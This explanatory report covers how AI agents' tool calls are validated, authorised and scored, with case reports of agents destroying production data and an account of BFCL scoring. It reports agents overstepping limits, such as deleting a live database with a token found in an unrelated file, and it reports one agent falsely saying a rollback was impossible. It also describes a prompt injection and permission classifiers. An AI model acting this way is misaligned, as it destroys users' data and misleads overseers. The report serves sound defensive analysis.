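# Scoring and Checking the Tool Calls of AI Agents Before They Change Data

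## How a tool call works and the three ways it can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that can act on other software, for example to look up an order, edit a file, send an email or move money. It does this through *tool calls*, structured requests in which the model names a function and supplies its arguments. Ordinary software then executes the request. People who deploy agents need to judge whether those calls were right, and would like to stop the wrong ones before they change anything.

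Both jobs have grown as agents do more than read data. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 public agent tools and estimated their use from download counts. Tools that modify something outside the agent rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads are a rough proxy, since a downloaded tool may never run, but the upward trend is clear enough. Stein also notes that agents in production have already deleted live databases by mistake.

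### The tool-call cycle

A shop's support agent might issue refunds through a tool called `refund_order(order_id, amount, currency)`. The developer first writes a *schema*, a machine-readable description of the tool's parameters, their types and which of them are required. Here `order_id` is a string, `amount` is a number and `currency` is one of a short list of codes. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, its platform inserts these descriptions into the system message, the standing instructions that a model receives along with the conversation. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a similar arrangement for Claude. The model therefore receives each tool as text, which takes up room like the rest of its input. OpenAI suggests starting with fewer than 20 tools.

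The customer writes in. Before any call, the model has to choose between calling a tool, asking for missing information and abstaining because no tool fits, a choice that Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, test separately from the call itself. If it decides on a call, it emits the function's name and a set of arguments in JSON, a text format of named fields and values:

```json
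{"name": "refund_order",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1182", "amount": 54, "currency": "USD"}}
```

The arguments are the call's *payload*. At this point nobody has received any money. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The shop's software parses the request, runs the refund and sends the result back to the model with the conversation so far. The model then either makes another call, which repeats the process, or writes its reply to the customer, which ends it.

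After the model requests a tool call and before the call runs, software can validate the payload, apply the company's rules, ask a person or refuse. Developers don't always control this step. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the developer usually sees those calls only after they have run. Developers can also take some decisions away from the model. OpenAI advises that if the customer has already picked order A-1182 from a menu, the program should fill in the order number itself so that the model can't get it wrong.

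Connecting a model to each new system used to require custom code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented as an open standard, replaces those separate connections with a common one. The Model Context Protocol documentation compares it to a USB-C port. A small program called a server offers tools. The agent's software sends a `tools/list` request to learn their names and schemas, and a `tools/call` request to use one. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), treats an unknown tool or a malformed request as a protocol error, which a model can rarely fix. The server reports other errors, such as a departure date in the past or a breach of a business rule, in an ordinary result with an error flag, so that the model can correct itself and retry. Servers must validate inputs and control access. The specification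 recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to deny calls. The main MCP libraries are now downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### Reading, writing and undoing

A *read operation* fetches information, while a *write operation* changes something outside the agent, for example by editing a record or file, making a payment or sending a message. In *τ-bench* (2024), a customer-service benchmark for agents, the shop agent has six read functions (such as finding a customer by email or getting an order's details) and seven write functions (such as canceling an order, exchanging items or changing an address). A mistaken read can expose private data or mislead the agent about what to do next, but it doesn't change the records.

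Some writes are easier to reverse than others. An agent that enters a wrong address can restore the old one if somebody notices before the parcel leaves, but it cannot unsend an email. MCP lets a tool's developer attach hints about whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive or only additive, and whether it is idempotent, meaning that repeating the same call has no further effect. A Model Context Protocol (2026) post on these annotations explains that without hints, software should assume that a tool writes, may destroy data and is unsafe to repeat. The hints can be false, since the developer of a malicious server can label a file-deleting tool read-only. The post recommends network controls and sandboxing instead for anyone who needs a guarantee.

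In this vocabulary, "destructive" also does not mean "irreversible". Sending an email destroys nothing, but it can't be undone. A shop may be able to recover a refund with a new charge, but an agent that retries after a timeout can refund $54 twice.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public interface. Of these, 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, and about 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Claude assigned these labels by looking at single calls out of context, and it often could not tell a real action from a simulated one, so the figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

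### One refund, three questions

Order A-1182 holds a $54 headset and a $120 keyboard. The headset arrived damaged, and the customer asks for a refund on it.

If the model writes "fifty-four" in the amount field, the call is malformed because the schema requires a number. A few lines of validation code will reject it without any information about the order. If the model instead writes 174, the total for the order, the call is well formed, so the parser accepts it and the payment system pays. But the call is incorrect, because the customer asked for the price of one item. To detect the error, a checker needs the conversation and the order record, or a *reference call*, which is the call that a benchmark's makers have marked as correct for the task.

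If the amount is 54, both the order and the amount are correct. But company policy requires the agent to verify the customer's identity before any refund, and the agent skipped that step. The call is correct but unauthorised. Its payload is identical to that of a legitimate refund, so a checker can find the fault only by using the rule and the earlier conversation.

The rule is realistic. The retail policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark in the same family, requires the agent to look up the customer by email, or by name and zip code, even when the customer has already given a user id. Before making any change to the database, the agent must then list the details of the change and get an explicit yes.

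Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, draw the same line between a well-formed action and a permitted one. Their program checks each proposed call against a formal policy before the call runs. With five Qwen models working through τ²-bench, it stopped 1,702 calls, which they sorted into overlapping categories:

- 551 calls did not fit the agent's tool interface, nearly all of them from telecom agents reaching for tools on the customer's own device.
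- 572 lacked authority. In 338 cases the agent tried to write without the customer's confirmation.
- 411 came too early, typically before the agent had authenticated the customer or read the record.
- 313 were calls that the policy rules out whatever approvals the agent has.

Another category covers calls that conflict with the current state of the world, such as cancelling a flight that has already departed. Most of the list concerns authorisation, partly because the program never uses the benchmark's reference solution and so lets through incorrect calls that break no rule. An example would be a $174 refund to a verified customer who absent-mindedly said yes.

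Whether an incorrect call is also unauthorised can depend on the wording of a rule. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) examines a case where two customers share a name and zip code and the lookup tool returns only the first match. Agents then change the wrong person's account, using a well-formed call and after a loose identity check. When the lookup returned every match, the two newest models in the study made no such writes. The researchers also tried adding a sentence to the policy stating that an ambiguous lookup does not authenticate anyone, which makes the same write unauthorised as well as incorrect. No two of the 500 customers in the benchmark's released data share both a name and a zip code, so the problem does not occur there unless the data are changed.

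Researchers took up the three questions roughly in order of difficulty. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces how benchmarks first tested whether calls had valid syntax and arguments, then whether agents completed whole tasks, and only recently whether agents followed safety rules while working on them.

### Where dangerous calls come from

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It describes a coding agent's mode in which a *permission classifier*, a model that allows or blocks proposed actions, replaces the human approver. The four reasons also apply to a shop with little change.

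An overeager agent understands the goal but goes beyond what it was allowed to do. It might use a credential it happened to find or delete something that was in its way. In the shop, it might refund the keyboard too because the customer sounded upset. An agent makes an honest mistake when it misunderstands what it is acting on. Anthropic's example is an agent that takes a shared resource for a test copy. In the shop, the agent might read the order total as the price of the headset. In a *prompt injection*, somebody plants instructions in content the agent reads in order to redirect it. Sankar and colleagues illustrate this with a retail agent that obeys text in a tool's output and bills the price difference on an exchange to an attacker's gift card. A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic had not seen this in practice when the page appeared, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 running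 the classifier, though it evaluates each model for it.

A real case can fit more than one category. In one incident behind Anthropic's examples, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That could count as overeagerness or as a mistake. A check at the point of execution doesn't require this distinction, since the response is to block the call either way. But the cause does affect which information the check can safely use. An agent under an attacker's influence may claim that the customer has already agreed, which is why the program built by Sankar and colleagues accepts confirmations only from its own trusted records.

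### Least privilege

The older defence is to give the agent less power, following the principle of *least privilege*. *SkillScope* (2026) quotes the classic formulation by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, that a program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies published guidance on agents that lists privilege escalation among the risks. GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* quotes the statement that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce".

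In practice, agents often have far more access than their tasks require, for a reason that predates AI. Software grants an agent access based on a credential, usually a password or token, and administrators issue credentials for roles. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that companies settled for roles because nobody could set up a person's access afresh for every task. A support agent's token may therefore allow it to refund any order for any amount, even when its task authorises only a $54 refund on order A-1182. The objects and actions that the user has permitted for a task are its *authorisation scope*, and a payment system that receives only the token cannot check a refund against that scope. The agent that deleted data belonging to the software company PocketOS used a credential that also allowed more than its task required.

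*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides the principle into five levels. In the shop example, the agent should see `refund_order` but no tool for deleting customers. It should be able to call `refund_order` only when the current step needs a refund. The call should accept only this order and this amount. The order lookup should return the items but not the card number. A helper agent that drafts the apology email should not inherit any power to issue refunds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls on developers to tie permissions to the current task instead of to a lasting agent identity.

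Agents often choose a more powerful tool than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test over 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a weaker one would have worked. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studies two remedies, security instructions in the prompt and extra training that makes escalation a last resort. Even where these help, the agent's credential still grants as much access as before. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) evaluates a design in which the model names the service it wants and trusted software outside the model attaches the credential. The model then never holds a secret it could leak or reuse, but developers must still decide separately how much access the credential grants.

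### Measuring a check

A *policy check* decides, before a proposed call runs, whether to allow it, block it or pass it to a person. It can fail in two directions. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, write $y_i = 1$ if action $i$ is out of scope and $\hat{y}_i = 1$ if the checker blocks it, with 0 otherwise. The *miss rate* is the share of out-of-scope actions that get through, and the *false-block rate* is the share of authorised actions that do not:

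$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\sum_i y_i\,(1-\hat{y}_i)}{\sum_i y_i}, \qquad \text{false-block rate} = \frac{\sum_i (1-y_i)\,\hat{y}_i}{\sum_i (1-y_i)}$$

The miss rate and the false-block rate should be read together, since a checker that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. A reviewer also needs to know how common bad calls are, because when they are rare, most blocked calls can be legitimate even if the false-block rate is low. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed refunds are out of scope. A check that approves 5 of those 20 and blocks 49 of the other 980 has a miss rate of 25% and a false-block rate of 5%. It blocks 64 refunds, and 49 of them, about three in four, are legitimate.

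Anthropic uses the same two measures, which it calls the false-negative and false-positive rates, but it counts dangerous actions where Yang and colleagues count out-of-scope ones. Its set of real overeager actions has 52 examples, so each one changes the miss rate by almost two percentage points. Someone also has to decide which actions are in scope. In one task that Yang and colleagues use, the user asks an agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose. The benchmark permits deleting only the user's own files, so it counts deleting a colleague's as a violation, even though the user never stated that limit.

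Rates like these come from several kinds of evidence, each useful for different things. An incident report shows that a failure can happen in a live system, and it often explains how, but it can't establish a failure rate. Benchmarks can, though only on invented tasks and against answers their makers chose. Expert audits test how far to trust those answers. Studies of model judges, which are language models that score calls, measure how well an automatic marker agrees with a better one. A proof covers every possible input under its assumptions. The guarantee from Sankar and colleagues holds if the program sees the true state of the database and every consequential call passes through it, but it doesn't establish that the company wrote the policy it intended. Simulated experiments can change one rule and hold the rest fixed, usually with a model playing the customer. Attack tests can reveal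 a vulnerability but can't rule out attacks that nobody tried. Studies of deployed products come closest to ordinary use, though the vendor often selects and labels the data.

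## Incident reports of agents that destroyed data

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production (live) database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. Both PocketOS and its infrastructure provider, Railway, published accounts of the accident, which makes it easier to examine than most, although the accounts disagree on some details.

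### The PocketOS deletion

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the incident on X the day after it happened, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database at Railway. Crane had not asked it to delete anything. The agent needed a token for Railway's API, the interface that other programs use, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says he didn't know it could do anything else.

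The agent then sent Railway a single request, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's identifier. Railway's software deleted the production volume and its backups without asking for confirmation. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds and left him with a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

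Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms the request, the token and the immediate deletion in Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He adds that Railway's dashboard would have held the same deletion for 48 hours, and that Railway recovered all the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that Crane announced the recovery on 27 April.

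Some reports give the wrong date. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. The same article says the incident happened one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. That puts the deletion on 24 April, which agrees with Crane's post and with Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

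Crane is the only source for the agent's behaviour before the request, including the staging task, the mismatch and the search for a token. Railway could check the request, the token's powers and the state of the backups. Abdelwahab also writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database, but he presumably relies on Crane for that. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery.

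Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about Railway's tokens. Crane calls every token "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access: to a whole account, to one workspace, to one project (or a single environment within it), and through a login system where the user grants an outside app specific permissions. Crane's token had the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token-creation page did not make the right choice obvious. The first three kinds limit where a token works, but he mentions no limit on what it may do there. If Crane's web domains belonged to the production system, a token confined to production might still have been able to delete the production volume.

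They also differ on backups, though both can be right. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab explains that the request set off a cascade that made the customer's backups look unavailable, while Railway kept separate disaster backups offsite. Crane therefore had no recent backup he could restore himself, and more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told him whether it could recover the data.

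Railway then changed its API to delay volume deletions by 48 hours, and it also delayed backup deletions. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) attributes the change to this incident. Abdelwahab also promised to revisit how customers choose a token's scope.

The request was well formed, and Railway's software accepted it because the token was valid. But it was incorrect, because it destroyed live data during a staging task, and unauthorised, because nobody had asked for a deletion. A schema check would not have helped, because the agent sent the request as a command line, and a tool that runs commands receives the whole payload as one string of text.

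### The written "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had done this. The reply began "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!" and then listed the rules the agent had broken. Crane presents the reply as "the agent on the record", and much of the coverage featured it.

The PocketOS agent's explanation of why it deleted the data is weak evidence of the cause. A language model asked for such an explanation generates new text from the conversation so far, which here included the rules, the commands and the request itself. It has no stored record of why it produced the earlier command. The agent's statement that it "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging may be accurate, but a model could write the same sentence about almost any accident of this kind. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be skeptical of the details because the chatbot had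 supplied some of them.

Crane confirms that the rules cited in the reply match his project's settings and Cursor's published instructions. But the rule it quotes in full forbids destructive *git* commands, and the deletion did not involve git, a version-control tool. The agent violated the intent of that rule more clearly than its wording. The reply also raises the possibility that staging and production shared a volume identifier. That would be a real technical cause, but neither Crane nor Abdelwahab confirms it or rules it out.

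An agent's statements after an accident can also be false. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor building an app on the coding platform Replit, reported that the platform's agent had deleted his production database although he had told it to freeze all changes. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked.

### Three more reports from 2026

The Replit case became the standard early example of an agent destroying data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development and production databases. A year later, a developer connected an agent directly to his live database, which made a similar mistake possible.

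*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) reports a case from a Reddit post, in which a developer let Claude Opus 5 run commands and fix problems in the database of a personal website. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure. Prisma's `prisma migrate diff` command compares two versions of that structure and can use a "shadow" database, a disposable one that Prisma empties and rebuilds. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow database. Prisma reset all 22 tables, and two of them disappeared because the old files it rebuilt from did not include them. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources.

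The command's name suggests a harmless comparison, but the value of one argument caused the damage. A filter that looks for words such as "drop" or "delete" would not have blocked the command.

In September, another developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* took the story from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had asked the agent to repair copies and leave the originals alone, and ten of eleven jobs went well. The last job was to rebuild a "mirror", a test copy of his project.

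*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("I broke something"; Antipov, 2026) explains how an agent came to delete live project files. An existing script could not refresh a mirror, so the agent wrote its own to clear out the old copy. That copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and erased what it found. The log recorded 55,550 deletions, only 7,332 of them from the old mirror. The script also wrecked the local git history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server. Antipov notes that nobody had independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

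In both cases the agent reported the damage without being asked. Such a report is useful as an alarm, whether or not its explanation is reliable.

The fourth report may not involve an agent's mistake. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* relayed a claim by anonymous sources of the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*. They said that the production company Mastiff had let an agent onto a server, where it deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, denies this. Its programme director first said that no "AI agent that acted independently" was responsible. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, pointed out that this did not rule out some use of AI. Five days later Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*,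 reported that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement. Both sides accept that the edit is gone, and TV4 says that the backup failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors are cutting the season again for 2027. Because the broadcaster's own inquiry contradicts the anonymous sources, this should not count as a confirmed agent deletion.

### Which barriers were missing

The cases can be compared by which of five common protections each had in place. The Replit entries draw on public statements by Lemkin and Masad.

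| Case | Narrow access | Separate environments | Confirmation by a person | Delayed deletion | Usable backup elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Not reported | No, added afterwards | Only an instruction to the agent | Not reported | Rollback worked |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | No | Yes, but the token reached production | No | In the dashboard only | Yes, held by Railway |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | No | No | No | No | In part |
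| Claude Code, September 2026 | No | Yes, but links led to live files | Not reported | No | No |
| *The Challenge*, October 2026 (agent's role disputed) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No, the backup failed |

With a narrow credential, the server checks each request against the token's permissions and refuses anything outside them, so the limit does not depend on the agent's judgment. Crane wants customers to be able to limit tokens by operation, environment and resource. In his case, the limit on operations would have mattered most, because a token that could only edit domains could not have deleted a volume. An operating system can similarly allow an agent to write in only one folder. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts commands this way, but Antipov notes that it does not run on Windows without an added Linux layer.

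Separate environments give tests their own database, files and credentials, so that a mistake in testing destroys only test data. This protection can fail if any connection leads back to the live system. PocketOS had a staging environment, but a token connected it to the live system. The developer in September had a mirror, but a set of folder links did the same. Prisma's shadow database is also meant to be separate, but the agent supplied the wrong address. Anyone checking an environment therefore needs to look at what it can reach rather than rely on a folder or database being labelled "test".

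A confirmation step holds an operation until a person approves it. Crane proposes typing the volume's name, or approval by text message or email. Typing the name is the weakest option, because an agent that can send the request can usually send the name too, so approval has to come through a channel that the agent cannot operate. A confirmation step also holds up the automated scripts that companies use to deploy software, because they call the same API with nobody present to approve the operation. The person approving a request also has to understand what it will do, which may not be clear from its wording. "Clear out the old mirror" and a command called `diff` would both have sounded reasonable to most developers.

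Delayed deletion, or soft deletion, hides the data and schedules the real erasure for later, so nobody has to be present when the deletion is requested. Undoing the deletion cancels the scheduled erasure. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been ample. But a company that closed on Friday afternoon might not notice a deletion until Monday, after the 48 hours had expired. The delay also protects only against operations that the provider treats as deletions, so it would not help if an agent overwrote every booking with blanks.

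Backups are the last resort, and they help only if the same accident cannot destroy them. At PocketOS, the backups visible to the customer were deleted along with the volume. The September developer had a similar problem because git kept his file history inside the project folder that the script was erasing. Backups can also be out of date. Railway's *Backups* describes daily, weekly and monthly schedules, and a company that restores from a monthly copy can lose up to a month of work. *The Challenge* shows the need to test that a backup can be restored, whoever deleted the edit.

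### Who was at fault

Crane blames Railway most, then Cursor. He argues that a provider should not let one request destroy a production database, and that Cursor's advertised "Destructive Guardrails" did not work. He adds that he was using the most capable model he could buy, with explicit safety rules. He thinks instructions to a model are advice, and that the API and the token system should handle enforcement.

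Others put more of the blame on Crane. Ram Varadarajan, who heads the security company Acalvio, told Hackread that the question was why anyone had given an agent production credentials "without a circuit breaker". Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* also points to the decision to give the agent access to production. Crane describes something less deliberate, a forgotten token in a file, but he accepts part of the criticism. In a reply quoted by PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026), he said, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." Reddit users also criticised the September developer for keeping no remote backup, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

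Abdelwahab argues that the API did what it had always done for anyone with a valid token. He says the agent acted on a misinterpretation of its task. He recommends Railway's own tools for agents, including an MCP server with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and writes that with them "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue." That claim is too strong, because a fixed set of tools can still include a destructive one. He also says that Railway's built-in agent submits every destructive operation for review. A customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported on Railway's forum (*Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*) that the built-in agent had deleted his database when he asked it to analyse a connection error. That report is unconfirmed, and the deletion may have happened before Railway added the review step.

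These positions conflict less than they seem to. The agent chose a destructive step that nobody had requested, the operator left a powerful token within its reach, and the provider executed the deletion at once. Changing any of these three would have prevented the loss or made it easy to reverse. Crane can remove a token only from his own computer, but Railway's delay now protects every customer. The delay also works without anyone knowing why the model produced the command, which matters because the "confession" reveals little about the reason.

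### Collections and the limits of case reports

Incident databases collect such stories, but they involve less verification than their format suggests. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, lists PocketOS as Incident 1469 and includes copies of press articles. One is the Cybersecurity News story with the impossible date. That story was published before the recovery, so a reader who opens only that article will conclude that the data are still missing. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, has an AI-generated summary that mentions "significant data loss" but not the recovery. The entry also lists real estate among the affected industries, perhaps because PocketOS calls its customers "rental businesses". These databases are useful for finding cases and comparing coverage, but the facts have to come from the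 people involved.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products for AI agents, so it benefits from a high count. The figure's meaning depends on whether one Reddit post was enough for a case to be included, whether several articles about the same accident counted once, and whether a disputed case like *The Challenge* would qualify. Without those rules, the figure can't support an estimate of how often agents destroy data, and it is best treated as a vendor's claim that many such stories exist.

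Even a complete list of accidents would not give an accident rate, because it would not include the number of risky commands that agents ran. Ten deletions in fifty thousand risky commands would be a rate a thousand times higher than ten in fifty million. Anthropic's estimate of the share of tool calls that are irreversible does not show how many of those calls were mistakes. Claude's prominence in the 2026 cases also does not show that it deletes data at a higher rate than its competitors, because a widely used product will appear in more accidents even if it is no more dangerous.

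Press coverage is also selective. Reporters hear about an accident when the victim posts about it, and a quotable apology from the agent makes coverage more likely. Tom's Hardware quoted the agent's reply in the headlines of both *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* ("Sorry, typo") and *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (a longer reply). Silent errors in customer records are less newsworthy, and companies that find them have little reason to publicise them. Near misses are made public even less often, apart from a few that Anthropic has described from its own use. Deletions by malicious outsiders are a separate problem, since an attacker will look for the weakest barrier.

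Causes remain uncertain even in the detailed cases. The victim usually tells the story first, often while angry and sometimes with a legal claim in mind; Crane had already contacted lawyers when he posted. The provider then replies, with its own reputation to protect. The table of barriers also relies on judgements made in hindsight. It lists PocketOS's badly scoped token, but nobody has counted the companies that keep equally powerful tokens in forgotten files and have not yet lost anything.

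## Benchmarks that compare calls with a reference answer

Benchmarks can provide error rates, which incident reports can't, because they test every model on the same tasks, with answers fixed in advance. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) originally stored the call the model should make, while τ²-bench stores what the company's database should contain after the conversation.

### Syntax-tree matching

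BFCL comes from the Gorilla project at UC Berkeley. Patil, Mao and colleagues built it from functions and requests that experts wrote or users contributed, as they describe in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (2025). They note that it is hard to decide whether a call is valid, since two correct calls can differ as text, for example in the order of their arguments or in spacing. They therefore use *syntax-tree matching*, in which a program parses the call into a function name and a set of arguments and compares each part with the reference call. The function never has to run, so the method works for thousands of functions. It also gives the same output the same mark every time. *Notation Matters* (2026), which compares data formats for agents on four benchmarks, rates BFCL the most reproducible of the four for this reason.

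Inspect Evals' *BFCL* reproduces one item. A user describes a die that lands on six 60% of the time and wants to know the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The schema has two whole numbers, `n` and `k`, and a decimal, `p`, and the reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. A model that copies the 60 from the question into `p` produces a well-formed call with the wrong value. (This item is from an older category, in which the scorer also ran the function and compared the results.)

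*ToolACE-DEV* (2025) lists four types of single-turn task. The model may have to make one call to the only function it is given, choose among two to four functions, make several calls at once, or both choose among functions and make several calls.

Meta's Llama Stack project contains a port of the scorer as it stood at version 3, which shows the order of the checks for a single call in Python:

1. The scorer parses the output as code. If parsing fails, the call scores zero. The parser keeps only named arguments, so `refund_order("A-1182", 54)` will fail later for lack of an order number.
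2. It counts the calls. A single-call task needs exactly one.
3. It compares the function name.
4. It looks for every parameter that the schema marks as required.
5. It rejects any argument that does not appear in both the schema and the reference call.
6. It checks each argument's type. A whole number may stand in for a decimal, but text may not stand in for a number.
7. It compares each value with a list of acceptable values.
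8. It looks for parameters that the model left out. The model may omit a parameter only if the list of acceptable values includes an empty string.

The scorer stops at the first failure, so a call with three faults gets the same kind of error label as a call with one. In the last check, the reference rather than the schema determines which parameters are optional. If the schema makes `currency` optional but the reference has no empty string for it, a call that omits `currency` fails.

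Before comparing text values, the scorer converts them to lower case, turns single quotes into double ones, and removes spaces and the characters `, . / - _ * ^`. According to a comment in the code, this is so that a model does not lose marks for writing "April 1 2024" without the comma. The rule could hide payment errors, because if a shop stored amounts as text, the scorer would treat "54.00" and "5400" as identical. Values stored as numbers must be equal, and list items must be in the same order as in the reference.

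Suppose the schema for the refund on order A-1182 requires `order_id` and `amount`, and the reference accepts "A-1182" for the order, 54 for the amount, and either "USD" or no value for the currency.

| The model's call | Result |
|---|---|
| Order "A-1182", amount 54, currency "USD" | Passes |
| The same call without a currency | Passes, because the reference allows the omission |
| Order written as "a1182" | Passes after normalisation |
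| Function written as `refund` | Fails on the name |
| No amount | Fails on a required parameter |
| An added `reason="damaged"` | Fails on an unexpected parameter |
| Amount "fifty-four" | Fails on the type |
| Amount 174 | Fails on the value |
| Amount 54, but the agent never verified the customer | Passes |

The procedure therefore catches the malformed refund and the incorrect one, but not the unauthorised one, whose payload matches the reference.

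If the customer had returned both items, the task would need two refunds, and the model could issue them in either order. For each reference call, the scorer searches the model's calls for a match that it has not already used. The model must make the same number of calls as the reference, and one unmatched call fails the whole task.

### When the model should not call

In BFCL's irrelevance tasks, none of the available functions fits the request. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which documents a Polish language model, explains that a model may say why no function applies or answer without a call. The scorer checks only that there is no call. In the Llama Stack port, output that fails to parse also counts as no call, so a model that attempts an irrelevant call with invalid syntax gets the same score as one that correctly abstains.

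A model that never used tools would get full marks on these tasks. BFCL also has the reverse test, "relevance", which a model passes by calling any function, whatever the arguments. However, EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the current version, says that this test does not count towards the final score. Only the ordinary tasks can therefore lower the final score of a model that abstains too much.

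Requests with missing information are harder to score, because the right response is a question. Version 3, which Gorilla announced in September 2024, added such requests in a set of multi-turn conversations. The model works in simulated systems, which LLM Stats' *BFCL-v3* lists as vehicle control, trading, travel booking and file management. After each turn, the scorer compares the simulator's internal state with the state that the reference calls produce. It also checks the model's path of calls, which is useful because looking something up doesn't change the state.

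One group of these conversations leaves out a parameter the model needs, and another withholds a function. Suppose a customer writes "refund my headset" and the agent has no way to find the order. If the agent guesses an order number and a refund goes through, the simulator's state will no longer match the reference. Asking for the number leaves the state unchanged. But comparing states does not measure the quality of the question, so "Which order is it?" and a vague request for more details score the same.

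Cai and colleagues separately score the agent's decision to call a tool, ask a question or abstain. They compared ordinary prompting with steering, which adjusts a model's internal activations while it runs. On Qwen3-8B, steering made the right first choice slightly more often than prompting (42.0% against 40.5%), but it did worse on the follow-up, when the agent has to handle the answer to its question (16.25% against 24.5%).

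### What version 4 rewards

Version 4 dates from July 2025 and adds what its makers call agentic tasks, meaning web searches that take several steps and tests of whether an agent can store and retrieve information in a memory. The overall score is a weighted average:

| Category | Weight |
|---|---|
| Agentic (web search and memory) | 40% |
| Multi-turn | 30% |
| Live (single-turn, contributed by users) | 10% |
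| Non-live (single-turn, written by experts) | 10% |
| Irrelevance | 10% |

In EvalScope's sample output, from a demonstration with ten tasks per category, the model Qwen-Plus scored 85% on both kinds of single-turn task and 95% on irrelevance, but about 36% on agentic tasks and 37.5% on multi-turn ones. Its overall score was 52%, but would have been 68% if the categories had been weighted equally.

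BFCL's weights favor models that can work through long tasks. A model that made every single-turn call correctly, abstained whenever it should and failed everything else would score 30%. Syntax-tree matching, BFCL's best-known method, now accounts for only a fifth of the total. The largest category mostly tests whether an agent can find information and keep notes. For choosing an agent to issue refunds, the multi-turn score is more informative than the overall one.

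A partial run can also give a misleadingly low overall score. According to the benchmark's software documentation, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the summary columns count any skipped category as zero. A team that ran only the single-turn tasks would therefore score at most 20% overall.

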